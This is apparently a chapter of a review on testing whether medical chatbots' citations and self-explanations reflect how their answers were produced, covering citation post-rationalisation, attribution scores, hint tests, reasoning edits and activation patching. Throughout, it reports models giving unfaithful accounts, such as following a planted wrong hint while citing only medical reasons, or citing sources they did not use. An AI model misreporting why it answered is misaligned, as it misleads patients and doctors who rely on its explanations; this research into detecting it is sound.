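Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, tested whether a newer model gives better references. They put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. The share of high-quality sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed papers, rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share of sources that fully supported their claims rose less, from 80.1% to 86.4%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and six sources in 2026 did not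 support their claims at all. A link to a reputable source is therefore weak evidence that the source supports the claim.

### Citations attached after the answer

Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT for references in a second message, after each answer was complete. The list it then gave can't have caused the answer, although ChatGPT may have searched the web unseen before answering. Some products openly separate answering from finding sources. At the time of the study *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Google's Gemini gave no sources in its answers, but users could have Google Search look for similar content afterwards. A green highlight came with a link to a matching page, which Gemini had not necessarily used.

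A link that appears within the answer may be no better. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for a model that answers from stored knowledge and then looks for a document to match. They tested for it in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its maker, Cohere, had trained to cite documents:

1. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
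2. The researchers copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage in view.

The copied words state no fact, so the altered passage still doesn't support the claim. The model had also made the same claim before the words were added, so it didn't need them. A citation that moves to the altered passage therefore reflects the copied words, not whether the passage supports the claim or the model used it. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited in the first answer.

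Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing:

attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | nothing planted)

The subtraction can reverse a result. In one version of the test, the researchers planted words in passages that the first answer had already cited for some other sentence. If any citation of the passage counted, the rate without planted words was 100%, because the researchers had picked only passages that the answer cited. With planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without that comparison.

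Their main test, like the one that produced the 57% result, used passages that the first answer had not cited, and its control rate was zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, moved its citation for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 25 of 864 (3%) on a set of web questions. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, it cited the episode instead, although the Ledger article was still in the input. Three search programs that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

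This test detects only one kind of unfaithful citation. A model that recalls the ibuprofen warning and then picks the leaflet that contains it would pass. If a citation moves, it shows how the model chose a source for its second answer, but this is weaker evidence about what produced the first answer.

A more direct test uses another condition that Wallat and colleagues set out but did not try. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, a faithful model should change either its statement or the evidence it relies on. A tester could delete the sentence about ibuprofen from a copy of the warfarin leaflet. If the chatbot repeats its warning and still cites that leaflet, the citation is false. If it switches to the ibuprofen leaflet or drops the link, it has behaved as a faithful model should.

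Some models may rely on shallow matching when they cite. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and found that whether it added a citation depended heavily on the document and the question naming the same thing, such as Uganda. A similar model could cite a leaflet because it contains the word "warfarin". Their evidence comes from one small model and mostly from very short documents. They also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so it remains unclear how often a citation fails to reflect how the answer was produced.

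### What the model already knows

Attribution scores do not fully fill this gap. They measure a passage's effect on the answer rather than its agreement with it, and a passage can score near zero either because it has nothing to do with the answer or because the model may have already learned what it contains. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage correctly stating that a certain command works in an older version of a programming tool. The passage supports the answer, but a model that learned the fact in training gives the same answer without it.

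To study this, Trinh and colleagues had to control what a model had been trained on. They took three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and further trained a copy of each on a collection of cybersecurity documents. When the models were given no documents to consult, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice security questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% after this training, and that of Qwen 3 8B from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers then assembled six passages, three from the collection used in training and three from a collection the models had never been trained on, and used GPT-4o to join them into one continuous text.

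They scored the passages with ContextCite, TokenShapley and two further methods, AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, and TracLLM, which repeatedly halves a long text to find the parts that matter. On the original models, they checked the k top-ranked passages against accuracy instead of the probability of the answer's words:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

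removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Utility measures whether the top passages are sufficient, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. For Qwen 3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a utility of 1.00, so they alone restored all the accuracy that all six passages had added. Their removal impact was only 0.44, apparently because the other three passages could supply much of the same information, as the second leaflet does in the knee example.

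The researchers then compared each method's rankings before and after the extra training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Scores from the three methods that score passages by the answer's probability also tended to fall once the model had learned the material. TokenShapley, which compares internal representations instead, changed much less.

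Finally, they tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from new ones. They used only questions that a model had got wrong before the extra training but now answered correctly without being shown any passages. Using simple rules, they labelled a passage as new if its score was high and as already known if it was low. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two smaller models, they also tried every other cut-off between high and low, and none did much better.

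Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when context and stored knowledge overlap. Whether the unstable rankings are unfaithful depends on what the score is meant to measure. If further training raised the chance of an ibuprofen warning without any leaflets from 0.40 to 0.88, and the chance with them stayed at 0.90, the leaflets' effect would fall from 0.50 to 0.02. A score that fell with it would correctly predict the effect of removing the leaflets. But the leaflets would support the warning as well as before, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.02 as a sign that they are irrelevant.

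The near-chance result is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because a model that can answer a question without any passages needs neither the familiar ones nor the new ones. Even a perfect measure of need could fail to separate them. The labels also record which collection a passage came from, not what the model used to answer. Still, the experiment shows that a low score can't distinguish a useless passage from one whose content the model has already learned. This problem will be common in medical chatbots, since patient leaflets mostly repeat well-known facts.

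A chatbot's operator can learn more from a simpler experiment, which is to ask the question many times without giving the chatbot any documents and count how often the advice stays the same.

### Tracing stored knowledge to training documents

Stored knowledge has sources too, in the texts that the developer used for training. An influence estimate measures how much one of these texts contributed to an answer:

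influence of document d = log p(answer | trained on everything) − log p(answer | trained on everything except d)

Retraining a large model once per document is impractical, so researchers use gradients to estimate how much each document affects the answer. Roughly, they calculate whether a small training step on the document would make the answer more probable. Text matching requires less computation and searches the training data for phrases from the answer. A match can show that a sentence was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that page.

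Neither method would find one source for the ibuprofen warning. Thousands of pages contain it, so each would have an influence close to zero, because removing any one of them from the training data would change almost nothing. Tracing is more promising for rare claims. If a chatbot recommends an odd dose that appears on a single web page, a match would point to a likely source.

The main obstacle in 2026 is lack of access to training data. Developers of leading models do not publish it, so Trinh and colleagues had to train their models on new material to be sure what the models had learned. Exceptions such as OLMoE, the small open model Nguyen used to test attribution scores, are mostly research models. A patient using a commercial chatbot can't trace its stored knowledge to the sources.

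### Is a checkable answer enough?

Because it is hard to establish why a model wrote a particular sentence, an explanation may instead show only which sources support it. In *From principles to practice*, Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) argue that explainability in generative clinical AI often works better as traceability and verifiability than as feature attribution. They would link statements to dated clinical sources where feasible, and visibly separate retrieved text from text the model composed. When the available information is insufficient, they would prefer the system to refuse rather than give a fluent answer.

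Tracing an answer to its sources is useful because a doctor deciding whether to act on a warning has to know whether it is true, and an attribution score can be accurate even when the statement is false. Someone with no access to the model can also check a source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for validating long medical answers claim by claim, which would have caught the error in the starting date for aspirin.

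However, links help only people who can follow them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) distinguishes nominal traceability, where a path to the evidence exists, from usable traceability, where the intended reader can follow it with reasonable effort. A link to a paywalled paper or a long guideline gives the woman with the sore knee only nominal traceability.

A more serious problem is that an answer can be fully traceable and still ignore the patient. Suppose the chatbot had told her, "Ibuprofen can relieve knee pain. Take the lowest dose that works," and linked both sentences to the ibuprofen leaflet. The leaflet exists and supports both sentences, so the reply would pass every citation check described above, but it would be dangerous for someone who takes warfarin and has had a stomach ulcer. Citation checks compare the sentences in an answer with documents, so they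 don't detect a missing warning.

Peng and Feng ask whether a source suits the user's situation, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. This check would catch the error if the reader knew that warfarin matters, but the woman asked the chatbot because she didn't know. A pharmacist comparing the reply with her message would notice the error at once. It would be much harder to spot if the overlooked fact were a poor kidney result from last spring, somewhere in several years of connected records.

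The approach Liu and colleagues favour could reduce the problem if the links also led to the patient's own data. A statement such as "because you take warfarin" could link to the entry in her medication list, which would help her spot a drug she has since stopped taking. But a fact the answer never uses gets no link. To find out whether the chatbot took her kidney result into account, someone has to change the result, run the chatbot again and see whether the advice changes.

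## Testing the model's own explanation

The woman with the sore knee could ask the chatbot why it warned her, which takes one message and no technical skill. Unlike a citation, the reply refers to her own situation. But "because you take warfarin" would sound plausible whether or not her taking warfarin actually led to the warning.

Experiments can still check the reason the model gives. If the mention of warfarin led to the warning, deleting it from her message should make the warning less likely. If nothing else mattered much, deleting her age or her sister's remark should change little. An explanation can fail by citing a feature that had no effect or by leaving out one that did.

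When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a tester can also edit that text and leave the question unchanged. Either kind of test needs repeated runs, because the same model can give different answers, and different reasons, to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, criticises existing tests for ignoring this variation. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. A chatbot asked to explain itself may therefore behave a little differently from the one the patient used.

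### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton and colleagues give an example of a model's explanations leaving out a factor that influenced its answers. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

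To measure such mismatches, they compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal concept effect is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the edited question and its answers to the original, averaged over the possible edits. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original and P′(y) its probability after an edit, the divergence is

D = Σ_y P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)]

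This measure is zero when the edit doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measures across all the concepts in the question.

For the knee question, with invented figures and natural logarithms, the calculation could look like this:

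| Deleted from her message | Probability of the warning (0.90 before) | Causal effect | Cited by model A | Cited by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 0.20 | 1.36 | 95% | 5% |
| Her age | 0.75 | 0.09 | 5% | 95% |
| Her sister's remark | 0.90 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose both models respond to the edits in the same way. Model A's explanations mostly mention the details that affect its answers, and its faithfulness score is almost exactly 1. Model B's explanations nearly always give her age as the reason, and its score is −0.41.

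Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions that describe a patient's visit, taken from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, wrote versions that each left out one concept, and judged which concepts the explanations cited. Each model answered every version 50 times. Because 50 answers are too few for precise estimates, the researchers used a statistical model to pool the data across questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size.

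| Model | Faithfulness on MedQA | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models may be due to chance. The factors the models cited tended to affect their answers, but the relationship was weak.

One of the 30 questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses more fluids and, later, meals. The task is to choose the best long-term management from options that include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care.

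| Concept | Claude: effect | Claude: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Removing her mental status affected Claude's answers far more than removing either of the other facts, yet Claude never cited it. A doctor reading its explanations would have concluded that the vital signs and the refusal had determined the answers. Across all the concepts in the question, Claude's faithfulness was −0.27 and GPT-4o's was 0.13, though both intervals include zero. GPT-4o's low score is less informative than Claude's because the effects in the table for GPT-4o are all close to zero and hardly differ.

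The edit may also have removed more than her mental status. The sentence that calls her alert and oriented also says she "is noted to be anorexic". If GPT-4o removed the whole sentence, Claude may have been reacting to the loss of the diagnosis.

Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. They remove one concept at a time, so if the rest of the case implies the removed concept, the model can still use it, and the measured effect will be too small.

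### Removing the evidence a model cites

Two studies from 2026 used simpler tests on more questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with an exact quote from the question. The researchers then replaced one of these quotes in the question with "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed for about 10% of the steps with ChatGPT-5, 12% with Claude and 11% with Gemini.

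They describe this as removing reasoning steps and conclude that most steps did not drive the answers. But they redact evidence from the question, and the model writes new reasoning each time. The test therefore shows whether the model needed that evidence, but it can't show whether the reasoning text contributed anything.

Redacting the words a model quotes doesn't always remove the evidence. In one case, a baby had light skin, silver hair and repeated infections. A model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers redacted those words, but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital "multiple times due to his bacterial infections". Most doctors would give the same diagnosis after that redaction. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the general point that redacting single steps cannot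 distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still in the question.

Removing steps spoiled more of ChatGPT-5's answers than it corrected, although Afolabi and colleagues rest part of their case on the opposite inference. On average, redactions corrected 31% of the answers that had been wrong and spoiled only 5% of those that had been right. But ChatGPT-5 had answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, and 5% of 92 is between four and five answers spoiled, while 31% of the other 8 is between two and three corrected. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two models. Some wrong answers would probably also have changed if the researchers had asked again without redacting anything.

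Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and a version of DeepSeek-R1, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered the questions and cited clinical concepts as the basis for each answer. The researchers then deleted the explicit mention of one concept at a time and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. By this measure, 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones, which the paper calls the correctness paradox.

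Some numbers in the paper's tables and text are inconsistent. For instance, the rates for correct and wrong answers combine to an average of 25%, and the stability of DeepSeek-R1's explanations is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. These differences are too small to affect the main findings, but they make the results for individual models less reliable.

### Could good reasoning produce the same pattern?

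Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible clinical language afterwards. But a model with perfect explanations could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model makes a diagnosis whenever at least three clues in the case point to it, and its explanation lists every such clue. If an easy case contains five of these clues, deleting any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stays the same and none of the five counts as causal. If a hard case contains exactly three, deleting any one changes the answer, so all three count. The explanation for the easy case therefore scores 0 and the one for the hard case scores 1, although both are equally faithful.

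The easy case is an example of overdetermination, and the paper's data fit this account. Bolla and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the six models answered them correctly. Cited concepts were more likely to pass the test on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.41. For MiniMax-M2.5, the pass rate rose from 3.5% on easy questions to 38.2% on hard ones. Since correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions, correct answers would score lower even if the explanations were equally good. The paper acknowledges that a deletion can leave redundant clues in place.

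Uncertainty would push the scores in the same direction. A model that only just prefers one option may switch after any small edit, or with no edit at all. If it gives its usual answer in 70% of runs and one other answer in the rest, two runs on the same question disagree 42% of the time, compared with about 8% if it gives its usual answer in 96% of runs. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its cited concepts passed the test (a correlation of −0.47). They take this as a warning that consistency can hide poor reasoning, but if they also sampled the new answers at random, random switching alone would produce some of the correlation.

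Their worked example may contain a case of this. When asked about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited "DiGeorge syndrome" among its concepts. That is the diagnosis it inferred, and the phrase does not appear in the case as the paper summarises it. The researchers list the concept as causal, though it is unclear what they could have deleted.

None of this rules out shortcuts. MedQA is public, so a model may have seen a question in training and remember the answer, in which case its clinical reasons would have no effect on the answer. Deleting all the cited concepts together would help show whether this had happened, because the imaginary model that counts clues would change its diagnosis, while one that had memorised the answer might well keep it. Deleting concepts the model did not cite would also help. If those deletions changed the answer just as often, the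 explanation would be no better than a random selection from the case.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

Adding a feature avoids the problem of redundant clues. Afolabi and colleagues put a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" after each of the same 100 questions, and checked whether the models chose the hinted option and whether their explanations mentioned the hint.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
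|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

This is better evidence of unfaithful explanations than the redactions. The models had just answered most of these questions correctly, so the hint must have caused most of the wrong answers, yet two of the three models gave medical reasons for them without mentioning the hint. Claude did sometimes mention it, but chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it did.

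Another manipulation had almost no effect. The researchers gave each model three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question whose right answer was a different option. The models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. Earlier models had often been misled by such patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which similar biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

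An explicit hint would be unusual in a patient's message, but patients do write things like "my doctor said ibuprofen would be fine". If such a remark led the chatbot to drop its warning, and the chatbot gave the low dose as its reason, the woman would not learn that it had merely agreed with her.

The 0% figures depend on how the researchers detected a mention. A program searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so an explanation that said "as the question indicates" would not have counted. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests several families of reasoning models, shows how much the detection method can matter. The measured rate at which the models acknowledged the hints was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet as the judge and 82.6% with a combination of word patterns and a smaller model. For hints that invite the model to agree with somebody, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. All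 the families acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure, as a relative's opinion does.

For reasoning models, the results also depend on whether researchers search the model's thinking or its answer. *Lie to Me* finds a gap between how often models mention a hint in their thinking and in their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) focuses on this comparison in models whose thinking can be read. A patient who reads only the answer could miss an admission in the model's thinking.

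Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint without being false. Suppose the sister's enthusiasm leads the model to write about how well ibuprofen relieves joint pain, and those sentences lead it to recommend a low dose. The written reasons contributed to the advice, although the explanation leaves out what prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints can change answers through the written reasoning. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that the hint test flagged as unfaithful was faithful according to other tests. Giving the models more computation also made them mention hints more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

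This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a fabrication. But it would hardly reassure the woman with the sore knee, who would most need to know about the sister's influence. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but say that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

### How doctors and patients rated the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also studied how readers judge such answers. They took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a forum where the public asks doctors for advice, and had each of the three models answer them briefly. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which.

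| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
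| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians preferred ChatGPT-5 on accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm. The lay people found its answers the hardest to understand, but trusted all three models about equally, with average scores close to 4. The ChatGPT-5 answers that physicians thought more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to follow. Raters within each group did not agree closely, so small differences mean little.

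The study presents the physicians' ratings as an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the patients' posts and the finished answers. They could judge whether an answer was correct, coherent and safe, but could not tell what had produced it. For example, they rated ChatGPT-5 and Gemini above 4 out of 5 for logical consistency, although the hint never appeared in either model's explanations of its wrong answers in the hint test.

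### Editing the reasoning instead of the question

Unlike the tests described so far, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changes the reasoning text. The study covers 14 models and four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. The researchers removed the final answer from a model's written reasoning, then cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, swapped two steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence. The model continued from the altered text and gave an answer.

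The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered the questions without writing any reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was again close to zero. The written reasoning seems to have contributed little to the models' answers on these questions.

The test has a gap because the model still had the original question, so it could have solved the problem again from the beginning if it detected a missing step. The average could also have stayed stable while some answers became right and others became wrong. And if a model can answer an exam question without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning has little to contribute. The result may therefore not carry over to a case that requires the model to combine several years of a patient's test results.

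In a further test, Xu and colleagues edited the question and checked whether the reasoning reflected the change. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

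Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so any fault usually lies in the reasoning. Writing about the wrong condition is clearly a fault, but the model may leave out a new age simply because it treats the age as irrelevant. The 72.9% figure includes both cases.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only when it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check an answer. Most of the models in the study are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 72.9% figure excludes the three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) because the researchers had not stored their reasoning for the edited questions.

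Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, reached a more favourable result with models that answer questions about X-rays and other scans. They changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and kept only edits that implied a different answer. Then they checked whether the model gave that answer. They either put the edited text in the prompt under the label "Evidence" or replaced the model's own reasoning with it, so that the model only had to complete the answer.

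| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Text labelled as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Text in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, for edits of presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| The same, for edits of left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the content. Their answers also depended strongly on how the text reached them. With LLaVA-Med, the same edits looked mostly ineffective in one version of the test and mostly effective in the other. When told that the text was "your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med followed only 16.0% of the edits, the opposite effect from placing the text where its own finding would appear. A chatbot may therefore treat a summary of its earlier reasoning differently from reasoning it has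 just written.

The weak response to edits that change the side is worrying, because confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. But the study included only 29 such edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

The two studies edited the reasoning differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Changing "enlarged" to "normal" suggests a particular new answer, while deleting a step does not. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words, and in one case it was only that the outline of the heart appeared enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing that word practically rewrites the answer. Bhowal and colleagues show that the models usually keep their answers consistent with what they have already written. It is still unclear whether the original sentence reflected how the model had read the scan.

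### What stated reasons can predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should make someone better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a woman who learns that she got a warning because she takes warfarin would expect a different answer for a neighbour who has the same knee pain but takes no medicines.

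They tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. Three of these concern health: whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, and whether breast cancer will return. For each question, the researchers picked a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Other models then predicted the answer to this second case, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

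gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for diabetes, at 43% on average, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

An explanation might help merely because it contains sensible medical reasons that most models would follow. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gain fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the drop is small, so most of what made the explanations useful was available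 to a different model given only the question and the answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. For breast cancer, misleading explanations were almost twice as common when the second case differed from the first in whether the patient had received radiotherapy.

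A doctor could reasonably use explanations with this record to form an expectation about a model, but they are too unreliable to establish what happened in a particular case. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average of this kind is no guarantee in safety-critical settings. They also say that extending the method from yes-or-no answers to free text is an open problem. All the medical tests of whether the stated reasons were the real ones have the same limit, since nearly all their questions had short or fixed answers. In their review of how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues call faithfulness the least covered part of the field and report finding no test of it on free-text answers about long patient records.

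Medical researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on the technique and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model worked. Barez and colleagues argue that such claims need a separate test of faithfulness, and that researchers should keep using written reasoning to communicate with people and to monitor models. They also point out that some failures are worse than others. Reasoning that leaves out a shortcut the model took may be incomplete without being false, but when a hidden bias decided the answer, the reasoning describes a process that never took place.

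For the woman's question, the chatbot's stated reason is a good guide to which edit to try first. She, or better a pharmacist, can open a new conversation, leave out the warfarin and see whether the warning disappears. If it does, the warfarin mattered. If it stays, her age or the ulcer may have been enough on its own, and the next step is to remove all three together. Finding a cause the explanation left out is much harder, because somebody has to think of it before they can test it. Some possible causes, such as the model's impression of her education, aren't words in the message, so nobody can delete them.

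## Finding the link inside the model

A researcher may be able to change what a chatbot has inferred about a patient's education inside the model, even though the patient can't delete that inference from her message. The model represents whatever it infers from a message as numbers, which it calculates while producing the answer. Anyone who has the model's weights, the values set during training, can read those numbers, overwrite some of them and see whether the answer changes.

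### Layers and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, has 80 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list. The numbers the model calculates along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

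In the knee example, the list of numbers at "warfarin" at first represents little more than the word. A few layers later, it might also represent the fact that the patient takes a blood thinner, and attention might carry that fact to the end of the message, where the model generates "Avoid". Researchers can't see this just by looking at the activations, which are thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token in every layer. They have to find out which numbers affect the answer and what those numbers represent.

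### Swapping activations between two messages

Activation patching shows which activations matter. For the woman's message, it could work like this:

1. Run the model on the original message and save its activations.
2. Replace "warfarin" with "metformin", a diabetes drug that does not thin the blood, and run the model again.
3. Run the metformin message once more, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as the MLP in layer 20 at the last token, with those saved from the warfarin message. Let the later layers continue as usual.
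4. Compare the outputs, then repeat step 3 for other places in the model.

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, measure the effect as

P = (LD_patched − LD_changed) / (LD_original − LD_changed)

where LD is the difference between the logits of two possible one-token answers, "angina" and "pneumonia" in one of their examples. For the knee question, the two could be "Avoid" and "Yes". Suppose LD is 3 for the warfarin message, −1 for the metformin message and 2 for the metformin message with the patch. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so activations from that one place restore three-quarters of the difference that the drug's name made.

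A high score means those activations are enough to bring the warning back when everything else comes from the metformin message. To test whether they are necessary, the researcher patches in the other direction, putting activations from the metformin message into the run on the warfarin message. This test can miss a real cause if the model carries the same fact along two routes, because blocking only one may change nothing, just as removing one of two leaflets changes nothing.

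Some high scores are also uninformative, because patching the first layer at the changed word practically puts "warfarin" back into the message, and patching the last layer at the last token copies the finished answer. Patches between these points can show where the model turns a drug's name into a reason for caution.

### Changing a patient's sex inside the model

Rewriting a message to change a patient's sex can also change other details, such as turning a boyfriend into a girlfriend. Patching lets researchers keep the text the same and change only how the model represents the patient.

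Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They found that information about gender is concentrated in a few MLP layers, which an early version of the study places in the middle of the model. Patching those layers changed the vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) that the models wrote for specific conditions. It also changed predictions that correlate with gender, such as a patient's risk of depression.

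This is causal evidence that the models' representation of gender affects their medical output. It does not by itself show a fault, since doctors diagnose depression about twice as often in women as in men.

Race was harder to change. The models spread information about it more widely, and patching altered it only partly. If patching race in one place had little effect on a prediction, the model may still have had the information elsewhere, so the result would not show that race had no influence.

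### Splitting activations into features

Patching the MLP in layer 20 swaps everything it computes, which might include the blood thinner, the patient's worried tone and the fact that the text is in English. Looking at single neurons, the units inside an MLP, doesn't separate these, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

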